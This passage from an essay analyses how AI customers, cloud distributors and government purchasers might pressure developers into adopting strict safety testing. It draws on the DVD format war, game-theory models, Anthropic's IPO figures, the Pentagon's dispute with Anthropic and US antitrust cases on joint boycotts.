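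So IBM moved the camps one at a time, first with a threat and then with an endorsement. This was more practical than a boycott because IBM could do it alone and stood to lose little by carrying out the threat. It would still have got a high-capacity disc that its own experts apparently thought was good. Companies that boycotted both discs would have had neither until the sellers gave in, and sellers are more likely to doubt a threat that would hurt the people making it.

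### How long sellers wait

In the example, each camp decides once, but real talks go on for months or years, and each side also has to decide when to give way. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compare three ways of arriving at a standard. In a committee, the two sides negotiate before either commits itself. In a market, they don't talk, and they end up with one standard if one side commits first and the other follows. In a mixture of the two, the sides keep talking, but either may go ahead alone. They find that the committee reaches a single standard more often than the market and, although it is slower, does better overall even after accounting for the delay. The mixture does better still. Kretschmer and Muehlfeld explain that it gives the two sides two chances to coordinate in every period instead of one.

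The DVD talks were a mixture of this kind. The camps signed up manufacturers and studios while they negotiated, and IBM threatened to trigger a market contest before the talks ended.

Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this waiting in a standards committee as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up. Each side sponsors a design, and only that side knows how good it is. The sides can't pay each other or blend their designs, so one of them has to concede. The sponsor of the better design has more to gain by holding out, so that design wins.

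Choosing this way causes delay. The length of the delay depends on what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, which is the difference between the winner's and loser's shares divided by the loser's share. If the winner gets 10 and the loser 6, vested interest is 4/6, or 0.67. If the sides agreed to share patents, and this raised the loser's share to 8 while the winner's stayed at 10, vested interest would fall to 0.25. In their model, the wait is proportional to vested interest, so the sides would agree in less than half the time.

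If both sides become twice as impatient, they agree in half the time, but the same design wins. So a buyer who only makes waiting more painful for everybody should expect a faster agreement, with the same result.

Real standards committees can be very slow. Farrell and Simcoe report that in 1991 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, took an average of 87 months to develop one. They also mention a committee on short-range wireless links that disbanded after three years because its factions could not compromise. That pace would not suit AI, where developers release new models several times a year.

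Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral outsider who cannot judge the designs but can end the contest by picking one at random. They find that the outsider should often let the contest run for a while before stepping in. Sponsors of weak designs concede before that point, so if the contest is still going, both designs are good and picking one at random does little harm. The outsider should step in sooner when vested interest is high. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a large customer could be this outsider if it had enough influence to get the market moving by itself.

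IBM came close to this in 1995, although it knew a good deal about both designs and backed a compromise, which the model rules out. Farrell and Simcoe add in a footnote that when everyone regards one company as the natural standard-setter, as the computer industry may once have regarded IBM, its opponents may give way at once. Sony and Philips did not give way until August, but IBM had no competing disc of its own, and for most of that time it had not said which disc it would support.

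Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. The first is that neither side earns anything until the two agree, which is roughly the situation a complete boycott would create. The second is that each side would rather accept the other's design than have no standard. AI developers already earn money without a common safety standard, and some may prefer to continue without one.

### Disagreement costs AI developers little

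Suppose two AI developers use different safety evaluations and neither will adopt the other's. A bank will have trouble comparing the two safety claims, and outside evaluators may have to learn two sets of procedures. But the bank can still buy both models, and both work as well as before.

Economists call what the bank is doing "multi-homing", which means using several incompatible systems at once. In their 2011 survey, Farrell and Simcoe observe that rival standards can coexist for a long time when people gain little from everyone using the same one. Computer users manage with many formats for digital pictures, for example. They also mention competing environmental labels for buildings and timber. These labels are assurance standards, so they are closer to safety evaluations than picture formats are.

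So disagreement causes AI developers little trouble beyond duplicate testing, and it doesn't drive away their customers. In a format war, shoppers have a selfish reason to delay buying a disc player, since it may become obsolete, and thousands of them can hold back without organising. Nobody puts off buying an AI model for fear that its developer's test methods will become obsolete. AI customers would therefore have to supply nearly all the pressure for a single standard, whereas the computer companies of 1995 were adding to pressure that already existed.

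Developers would also give up more by accepting a strict safety standard than the disc makers did by merging their formats. Sony and Philips gave up some royalties for a share of a bigger market. An AI developer that accepts strict tests may have to release models later, add safeguards that irritate users, let outsiders see its records, and occasionally keep a profitable model off the market, and many of the people who benefit are not its customers.

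The table shows both cases on the same scale, and all its figures are illustrative. "Victory" for an AI developer means that all its rivals adopt the evaluations it already uses.

| | Disc maker in 1995 | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement (merged disc, or strict common standard) | 6 | 7 |
| No agreement | 3 | 9 |
| No agreement, if buyers refuse and settling is to pay whenever *q* is below 67 per cent | −2 | 1 |

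Without pressure, the developer gets 9 from disagreement and 7 from the strict standard, so it holds out even if it is sure that nobody else will give way. Customers would have to cut the 9 to 4.75 just to bring the developer to the 43 per cent threshold at which the disc makers started. To reach 67 per cent, they would have to cut the 9 to 1, a loss of 8, compared with 5 for the disc makers. Other guesses would give other figures, but as long as a developer prefers disagreement to the strict standard, part of the customers' pressure only cancels out that preference.

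An undemanding common standard would be much easier to get. It would save duplicate testing and change little else, so a developer might value it at 9.5, slightly more than having no agreement. Customers who asked only for "one standard" could well get it and gain very little. Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 paper describes how committees break deadlocks this way. A group working on modem standards could not choose between two protocols, so it put both into the standard. A safety standard written this way would list several acceptable tests and let each developer choose its own thresholds.

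Waiting may also favour the richest developers. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms often want a standard more than large firms do, and that a war of attrition may therefore favour the large firms' proposals. In AI, the developer that could most easily do without the refusing customers' business would have the most influence over the standard they finally accepted.

### When developers want the rule themselves

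All this assumes that strict testing is only a burden to developers. But a developer might be glad to test strictly if it could be sure that its rivals would too. Such a developer fears losing sales to a competitor that skips the tests and releases first, so customers who enforced a common rule would be protecting it.

The game in that case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by letting the other down but both would do better if neither did. Here are one developer's payoffs, again with invented numbers:

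| | Rival tests strictly | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests strictly | 6 | 3 |
| Developer cuts corners | 8 | 5 |

The developer gains 2 by cutting corners, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both cut corners and get 5 each, when they would have got 6 each if neither had.

If customers move business worth 3 from the developer that cuts corners to the one that tests strictly whenever the two differ, each developer gets 6 for testing strictly and 5 for cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Both therefore test strictly, and both are better off than before. Any shift worth more than 2 would have the same effect.

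This is much easier for customers than a boycott because they change supplier instead of going without AI. They lose little by carrying out the threat, so developers have less reason to doubt it.

This only works, though, if developers are better off when everyone tests strictly. Suppose strict testing is more expensive, so that each developer gets 4 when both do it. The same shift of business then leads one developer to test strictly, sell to the careful customers and get 6, while the other cuts corners, sells to everyone else and gets 5. Neither would gain by switching. The careful customers get what they wanted, but the public is still exposed to the badly tested model. To make both developers test strictly, customers would have to shift business worth more than 4.

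Developers that the customers can't pressure, such as those that publish their models' weights, could also undermine the arrangement. If a company that ignores the standard can win the sales that strict developers lose by releasing more slowly, strict testing becomes less attractive to all of them.

It is hard to tell how far developers think this way. President Trump said of the companies that signed the White House accord, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies that worried about rivals cutting corners would want that. But a company that doesn't want strict rules might still sign a nonbinding accord when the president invites it to the White House.

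*Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) points out that firms in one industry may disagree about whether to fight over a standard or compete within one, and AI developers probably disagree too. A developer that already spends heavily on evaluations would lose little under a strict standard, while its rivals' costs would rise. One that spends little would lose much more. IBM had to persuade both camps to get a single disc format. AI customers could instead start by moving their business to the developer whose testing is already closest to what they want.

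## How much AI developers stand to lose from a refusal

A developer deciding whether to accept strict safety testing has to weigh the cost of the testing against the sales it might lose by refusing. Outsiders had to guess at most of those sales until October 2026, when Anthropic published detailed accounts in its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. The figures give buyers some reason to hope developers would agree, mainly if the request is cheap to meet.

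### When it pays to give in

Suppose a group of buyers threatens to stop buying until a developer meets their standard. On money alone, the developer should give in if

*p* × *m* × *R* × (1 − *s*) > *C*

Here *R* is the revenue the buyers would withhold, *m* is the developer's profit margin on that revenue, and *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance that the buyers carry out the threat. *s* is the share of the lost business the developer could replace by selling the freed computing capacity to somebody else, and *C* is the cost of meeting the standard.

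A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would lose $5 billion in sales if buyers who account for 20 per cent of that revenue stopped buying for six months. At an assumed profit margin of 50 per cent, it would lose $2.5 billion in profit. If the buyers threaten to stop and the developer sees only a 20 per cent chance that they will carry out the threat, its expected loss is $0.5 billion. If it could also resell four fifths of the unused capacity, the expected loss would fall to $0.1 billion.

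If the standard requires an outside audit that costs $50 million, the developer should pay for it in either case. But if the standard instead requires two more months of testing before a release, and the new model would have raised revenue by 20 per cent, the developer should refuse and risk the boycott. Two months' revenue is about $8.3 billion, so the delay would cost about $1.7 billion in sales, or $0.83 billion in profit.

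All the inputs to this table are assumptions:

| Chance that buyers carry out the threat | Capacity resold | Expected loss | Worth a $0.05 billion audit? | Worth a $0.83 billion delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | $0.5 billion | Yes | No |
| 20% | Four fifths | $0.1 billion | Yes | No |
| 50% | None | $1.25 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | Four fifths | $0.5 billion | Yes | No |

If the developer can't resell any capacity, the buyers need to convince it that the chance of a boycott is at least one in three. If it can resell four fifths, even a boycott it considers certain would cost it less than the delay. A higher margin wouldn't help the buyers, because it would raise the cost of the boycott and the cost of the delay in the same proportion.

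The answer depends on how much the new model would have earned. If it had raised revenue by only 10 per cent, the delay would cost $0.42 billion, and a 20 per cent chance of a boycott would be enough, as long as the developer could not resell the capacity.

Developers may also lose more from an audit than the fee. If the auditor has the power to hold up a release, developers risk a delay with every new model. So they may well agree to audits but resist any rule that gives the auditor a say over release dates.

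### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

The developer in the example is about the size of OpenAI, whose sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

News outlets had put the figure at $70 billion in September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the difference comes from accounting methods. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. OpenAI's method is better for estimating buyer leverage, because a developer can't lose money that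 would have gone to the cloud company.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. About 80 per cent of that came from businesses that pay by usage. OpenAI is probably less exposed to a boycott by businesses because it also sells ChatGPT subscriptions to many individuals, who would be much harder to organise than companies.

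Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). In principle, those five could mount a boycott as large as the one in the example. If they had bought nothing in the first half of the year, Anthropic would have lost roughly $4 billion in revenue. With the same assumed margin and a 20 per cent chance that the boycott happens, the expected loss from such a threat is about $0.4 billion, or $0.08 billion if Anthropic could resell four fifths of the capacity. A two-month delay would have cost it about $0.54 billion at its first-half revenue, so the threat would again justify an audit but not a delay.

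Without those five, the organisers would need many more members. Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 of them pay at least $10 million. Some of the five may also be cloud companies. A June investor analysis by PitchBook (2026) treated the growth in spending by Anthropic's existing customers as uncertain until someone had calculated it without Google and Amazon.

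Anthropic could also afford to wait out a refusal. Fried reports that the company held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, over thirty times what the five customers would have withheld.

The condition may still understate the threat to a company that is about to sell shares. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June, according to Fortune (2026), largely because of the growth they expected. If news of a boycott reduced that value by 1 per cent, its owners would lose $9.65 billion on paper, more than twice the revenue withheld. It is hard to know whether investors would react that way, because they might expect the customers to return within six months.

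### Customers waiting for capacity

A developer can resell more of its capacity if other customers are waiting for it, and at Anthropic they probably are. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said computing power can be a bottleneck at the company's current rate of growth. When a data centre opens late, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers, or pay more for capacity elsewhere.

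Fourteenfold growth in a year averages about 25 per cent a month. At that pace, new business would replace the five largest customers in about six weeks.

Anthropic could also give its researchers the computing capacity that a boycott freed up. Kahn reports that in the first half of the year, the company spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A boycott over safety testing might then speed up work on the next model, which the buyers presumably wouldn't intend.

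This could change quickly. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in cloud purchases that Anthropic has committed to make, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Anthropic must pay much of this even if its customers use little of the capacity, and it expects its growth to slow. If demand falls short of the new capacity, each departing customer will leave Anthropic paying for computers that it has no other customers to use.

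In the condition, *s* would fall towards zero, and *m* would rise towards 100 per cent because losing a sale would save Anthropic almost nothing. The threat from the five largest customers would then be worth $0.8 billion instead of $0.08 billion, even though the same customers would be making it and would be no more likely to carry it out. A delay would cost more too, since a late model would also leave computers idle. A glut is therefore the better time for buyers to threaten a developer.

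OpenAI may be closer to that position. Its sales did not grow in October and November, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. It seems not to have a long queue of customers, though flat sales could also mean it had no spare capacity to sell.

### How quickly customers can leave

Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or end the agreement with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering lower prices to enterprise customers that sign for several years and promise a minimum spend. By June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. A customer that had promised a minimum spend would still have to pay it while boycotting Claude.

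Removing a model from a company's software is often harder than ending the contract. PitchBook credited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with 54 per cent of the enterprise coding market in June. It argued that companies had built the tool so deeply into their compliance procedures and the systems they use to test and release software that swapping the underlying model would not displace it. PitchBook was rating how well Anthropic could keep its customers, so it had reason to look for such obstacles, but they are plausible. If customers need six months to wind down their use at a steady rate, they withhold only half as much in that time as they would by stopping at once, which cuts the $5 billion in the first example to $2.5 billion.

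The fees hardly matter to the largest buyers. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. They would worry far more about the work their staff could no longer do, so a developer should set *p* higher when buyers have an acceptable alternative.

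If no American developer accepts the standard, customers could switch to open-weight models, including the Chinese ones from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic has reason to take this seriously. Fried describes an investment in the company as partly a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper alternatives improve.

But threatening to switch to an open-weight model is awkward for buyers who say they care about safety. The open model may have been tested less than the one they are leaving, and anyone who downloads its weights can try to train the safeguards out of it. Buyers could test the model themselves or pay an outside evaluator, but they would then be taking on much of the work they wanted the developer to do. A developer that knew this would probably expect most of them to stay.

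### The cloud companies' divided interests

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could threaten a developer with a much larger loss than any group of enterprise buyers could. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' online marketplaces. That is about $8 billion, twice as much as the five largest customers would have withheld, and only three companies would have to agree. Anthropic would not lose all of it, because marketplace customers could still buy from Anthropic directly. But some would stay with their cloud company for convenience and use another model from the same marketplace.

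The distributors also supply developers with computing. A cloud company that cut off a developer's computing would do far more damage than one that stopped reselling the developer's models, but it would be refusing to sell rather than to buy, and would presumably break a long contract. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is easier to leave. Anthropic expects to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, but Fried notes that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX owns xAI, so the supplier that can most easily withdraw is also a competitor.

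All three distributors also own shares in Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion before April 2026 and then promised up to $25 billion more, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to Amazon's accounts as quoted in AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

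These shares give the cloud companies little direct control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company will be able to choose most of the directors. A cloud company that wanted stricter testing would have to ask for it as a supplier or reseller.

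These ties arguably make the distributors more likely to press for safety, because they have a great deal of money in a company that a serious accident could ruin. Anthropic warns investors that insurers, perhaps even the whole insurance industry, may be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A large shareholder would therefore bear part of the loss. Distributors also know much more about the models than a bank does, and they could apply pressure privately, for instance by delaying a new model's listing until they had seen certain test results. In 1995, IBM achieved more with a private warning than the five computer companies had with a public recommendation.

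The opposing argument seems stronger the more expensive the demand is. A distributor that refused to sell Anthropic's models would lose its cut of the sales, hurt a customer that owes it billions for computing, and reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic. If, hypothetically, it owned 10 per cent of Anthropic and the refusal cut the company's $965 billion valuation by 5 per cent, it would lose $4.8 billion on those shares alone. Even a cautious investor may want less testing than the public would, because a shareholder can lose no more than its stake, while an accident with a dangerous model could do far more damage to the public.

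The distributors also develop models, so their motives for refusing one would look doubtful. If Google stopped reselling Claude on safety grounds, some of Claude's users would probably move to Google's Gemini, and Anthropic could fairly ask whether safety was the real reason.

On balance, the cloud companies have more leverage than any other buyer, but less reason to use it to demand a strict standard. They could quite easily require a published audit before they list a model. An audit costs little compared with the sales at stake, and their enterprise customers might welcome it. A rule that regularly delayed releases would cost them money in several ways, so they seem unlikely to propose one.

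### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In 2026 a very large buyer, the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), threatened an AI developer to get fewer restrictions and carried out the threat.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used Claude in Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir, and elsewhere. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

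Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeals court's opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept that wording. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a risk to the department's supply chain, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

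The contract was small for Anthropic: even if the department had paid all $200 million in the first half of 2026, that would have been about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The government's other measures were far more dangerous. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists an order that all federal agencies permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. An ordinary customer has no power to stop a seller's other customers from doing business with the seller. The large cloud companies are defence contractors, so if the ban had held, Anthropic could have lost much of its computing supply and the half of its revenue that came through their marketplaces.

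Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. MeriTalk reported that by April Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon, but other agencies could still use Claude, and defence contractors could use it in work for other customers. The federal appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's exclusion in place while it considered the case. The court described what Anthropic faced as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

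The two courts then ruled in opposite ways. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in late August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic and called the designation before it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can go on excluding Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

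The Pentagon has finished leaving Anthropic, later than it had planned. Its 180-day deadline passed in early September. On 10 September a senior official, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the department had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC story published in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The switch took about seven months, even with an order from the top. Classified military systems are probably slower to change than a bank's, but the time it took is a reason to doubt that large buyers could stop all at once.

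Models from OpenAI and xAI took over much of the work, presumably on the terms that Anthropic had refused. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude, though he had an obvious motive to say so. He also said that depending on one model had been a mistake and that the department's first aim was now to have several. Having several suppliers can make a buyer's next threat more believable.

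Anthropic did not give in, and its revenue grew sharply in the same months. But the company warns in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court, and that customers might delay buying or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

The dispute suggests that even a very large organisation can't force a developer to change its terms if that organisation provides little of the developer's revenue. But the Pentagon got most of what it wanted by taking its business to companies that would agree. Buyers who want stricter testing could do the same if at least one good developer is willing to provide it.

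Anthropic's refusal is an imperfect test of a safety boycott because *C*, the cost of giving in, was mostly not financial. Anthropic would have had to drop limits it had publicly defended as a matter of principle, and it might have lost staff or other customers by doing so. A developer that dislikes a testing standard only because it is expensive should give in more easily. But one that objects on principle to letting outsiders decide when it may release a model could be as stubborn as Anthropic was.

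The Pentagon's supporters make a serious argument that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026) raises this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the judges in the majority in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the contract allowed.

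That worry is about whether a model will behave as its developer promises, which safety evaluations are also meant to settle. A hospital or a bank might want evidence that a model will refuse dangerous requests, while the Pentagon wanted to be sure that it would not refuse lawful ones.

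## Forming a buyers' group within competition law

The Pentagon could order its own offices to drop Claude. Customers that each supply a small part of a developer's revenue have to persuade one another first, and each would rather let the others refuse to buy. A binding agreement would help, but buyers who agree to boycott a seller can be sued for it.

### Twenty buyers and a pledge

Suppose a developer has 20 equal customers and will accept a strict testing standard only if at least 12 stop buying. Each customer that stops loses 5, because its staff have to manage without the model for a while. The standard is worth 8 to every customer, including those that keep buying. If 12 stop, the customers together gain 160 and lose 60, so as a group they should want this.

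What a single customer should do depends on the other 19:

| Other customers that stop | Result for this customer if it stops | Result if it keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | −5 | 0 |
| Exactly 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 or more | 3 | 8 |

The first customer to stop buying loses 5 and achieves nothing, so nobody wants to start. If 13 have stopped, any one of them can free ride by going back to buying, and get 8 instead of 3, because the remaining 12 are enough.

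A group of exactly 12 would be stable, because a member that left would lose the standard and end up with 0 instead of 3. But the group would be hard to form. A customer that has to guess what the others will do should stop only if it sees more than a 5 in 8 chance (about 63 per cent) that exactly 11 of them will stop. If the other 19 decide independently and are all equally likely to stop, that chance is at most 18 per cent, however likely each of them is to stop.

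A conditional pledge makes customers more likely to act together. Each customer signs a promise to stop buying, but the promise binds nobody until 12 have signed. A customer that signs when too few others do loses nothing, so the −5 in the table becomes 0. Signing is then at least as good as not signing, unless 12 others will sign anyway.

The pledge removes the fear of being stranded, but each customer would still prefer to be one of the eight who let others do the work. The organisers could prevent this free riding by requiring all 20 signatures. But then any single customer could block the plan, and a cloud company that owns part of the developer might well do so.

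They also have to guess the number 12, since a developer is unlikely to reveal how many customers it can bear to lose. If they recruit 15 to be safe, three members are surplus, and every member can reasonably hope to be one of the three. The pledge would then need a penalty of more than 5 for leaving to keep all 15 in. A contract that fines any of 15 companies for buying from a particular seller would be among the hardest for a buyers' group to defend in court.

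If there is a 50% chance that the developer will give in as soon as it sees the signatures, the expected cost of signing falls from 5 to 2.5. The five computer companies had an even easier decision in 1995, because withholding an endorsement cost them almost nothing.

### What large buyers already require

Some large buyers already set conditions for AI suppliers without coordinating with anyone. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems, including large language models, to declare each year that it follows the company's data protection requirements, which have a section on AI. The supplier must also either pay for an independent assessment against that section or submit a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. If a supplier misses the 90-day deadline for its declaration,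 its status turns "red" and Microsoft's purchasing system won't process new orders from it.

So Microsoft already refuses to buy AI without outside assurance, and it uses software to enforce that rule. But the assurance doesn't cover the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess its risks and keep improving its procedures, but lets it decide how much risk to accept. An auditor could certify the developer of Heron, the imaginary model described earlier, whether the developer had set its biological threshold at 60 per cent or at 80. And because Microsoft accepts the certificate alone, a supplier could satisfy the rule without testing its models for biological weapons risks.

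A single buyer can also change its rules at any time. The March 2026 version of Microsoft's supplier rules has 63 requirements, down from 67, according to SCH Group's guide for suppliers, *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*.

The US government has loosely connected its AI testing to its purchasing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develops the government's methods for evaluating AI models, and the General Services Administration (GSA) handles purchasing for federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding between them on 18 March. CAISI will help GSA evaluate the performance, security and functionality of models on USAi, a platform where agencies try out and adopt AI. GSA says the two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies, and that the goal is to help agencies adopt AI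 faster and more securely.

Neither announcement makes a test result a condition of sale, and the tests they describe measure how well a model does an agency's ordinary work. But the memorandum brings the government's testers and buyers into regular contact, which would make a purchasing rule easier to write later.

Banks check their suppliers partly because their regulators insist on it. American bank regulators issued joint guidance in June 2023 that tells banks to investigate a supplier before signing a contract and to monitor it afterwards. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is stricter. If a technology supplier supports a critical function, the bank's contract must give the bank the right to inspect and audit that supplier. These rules are meant to keep banks running and their data safe. A bank could use its audit rights to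 ask how often a model fails, but it would struggle to justify asking whether the model could help someone culture a virus.

Insurers might care more about harm to outsiders, because they could have to pay for it. They could make a safety audit a condition of cover, much as they inspected factory boilers in Victorian Britain. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurers may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, and an insurer has no financial reason to inspect a risk its policy excludes.

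### Who could bring the buyers together

Nobody in AI is in quite the same position as Alan Bell, whose company could judge both disc formats and had none of its own. The cloud companies have the experts but also a stake in the result. Banks and hospitals are more neutral but know much less, so they could form an association to hire experts.

GSA is probably closest to Bell's position. It buys for a huge organisation, can call on CAISI's testers, and has no model to sell. The main American competition statute also doesn't apply to the federal government's own purchasing. If GSA adopted a testing rule, each company could copy it for its own reasons, without the companies agreeing among themselves.

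The drawback is that the government may want a different standard. Given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, GSA could plausibly end up with one that strictly limits models' refusals of lawful requests but is lax about dangerous abilities.

A convener also has to get the sellers to attend, and even Bell couldn't always do that. Both disc camps promised to come to a May 1995 meeting near Tokyo, and representatives of IBM, Apple, Hewlett-Packard and Compaq flew to Japan for it. Toshiba's side then withdrew, citing antitrust (the American term for competition law). The Los Angeles Times called this "a puzzling explanation, coming so late".

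The concern had some basis. The same newspaper reported that earlier in the year the Justice Department had been looking into allegations that Sony and Philips's alliance on the CD broke antitrust law, and Bell was now asking the main rivals in a new market to discuss a single design. But Toshiba's side also believed it was winning and had little wish to compromise. It is hard to know which reason mattered more. An AI developer that didn't want to discuss a common safety standard could raise the same antitrust concern, and its customers would find it just as hard to tell whether it was sincere.

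### When a joint refusal breaks the law

In the United States, a company acting alone may generally choose which sellers to buy from, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, "per se", which means without asking whether they did any good. They weigh most others under the "rule of reason". The challenger has to show harm to competition, the defendants can reply with benefits, and the judge considers whether they could have achieved those benefits in a less harmful way. A defendant that loses to a private plaintiff pays three times the damage.

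Joint refusals can fall into either group. AI buyers should worry most about the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961). The American Gas Association tested gas burners for safety, utility and durability, and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. According to Whittemore's summary for law students, *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas & Coke Co*, some gas distributors belonged to the association and refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. Radiant, whose ceramic burner had no seal, alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them.

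The lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant had not shown any harm to the public. The Supreme Court reversed them and held that a refusal like this is unlawful by its nature, even if the victim is one small manufacturer whose failure would hardly affect the economy. The Court had to assume that Radiant's allegations were true, so it never decided whether anyone had rigged the tests.

Cloud distributors that jointly kept a model off their marketplaces until it passed a safety test would be uncomfortably similar to those gas companies. The developer needs those marketplaces to reach many of its customers, and the distributors also sell competing models.

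The Court narrowed the outright ban in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About a hundred office-supply shops had formed a cooperative to buy in bulk. It expelled one member, Pacific, without a hearing, and Pacific sued it for organising a boycott. The Court decided that judges should weigh such an expulsion's effect on competition, rather than condemn it outright, unless the cooperative has market power or controls something its competitors can't do without. It said the boycotts it had condemned outright were mostly attempts by firms to hurt competitors by cutting them off from supplies or customers.

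A hospital and a law firm don't compete with Anthropic or with each other, so a court would probably weigh the effects of their joint refusal to buy instead of condemning it outright. A small group won't have enough leverage over a developer, but a larger one is more likely to have market power, which tends to increase the legal risk.

The buyers' best moral argument might not help them in court either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees.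 The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that better pay had improved their clients' defence, but it still condemned the boycott outright.

AI buyers would be in a better position than those lawyers because they would not be fixing a price. But they probably couldn't justify a boycott by arguing that it made a pandemic less likely. They would do better to argue that a common test benefits competition. That argument seems good, because customers can't judge a model's safety by themselves, and a common test lets careful developers win business they would otherwise lose to careless ones.

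### Writing the standard fairly

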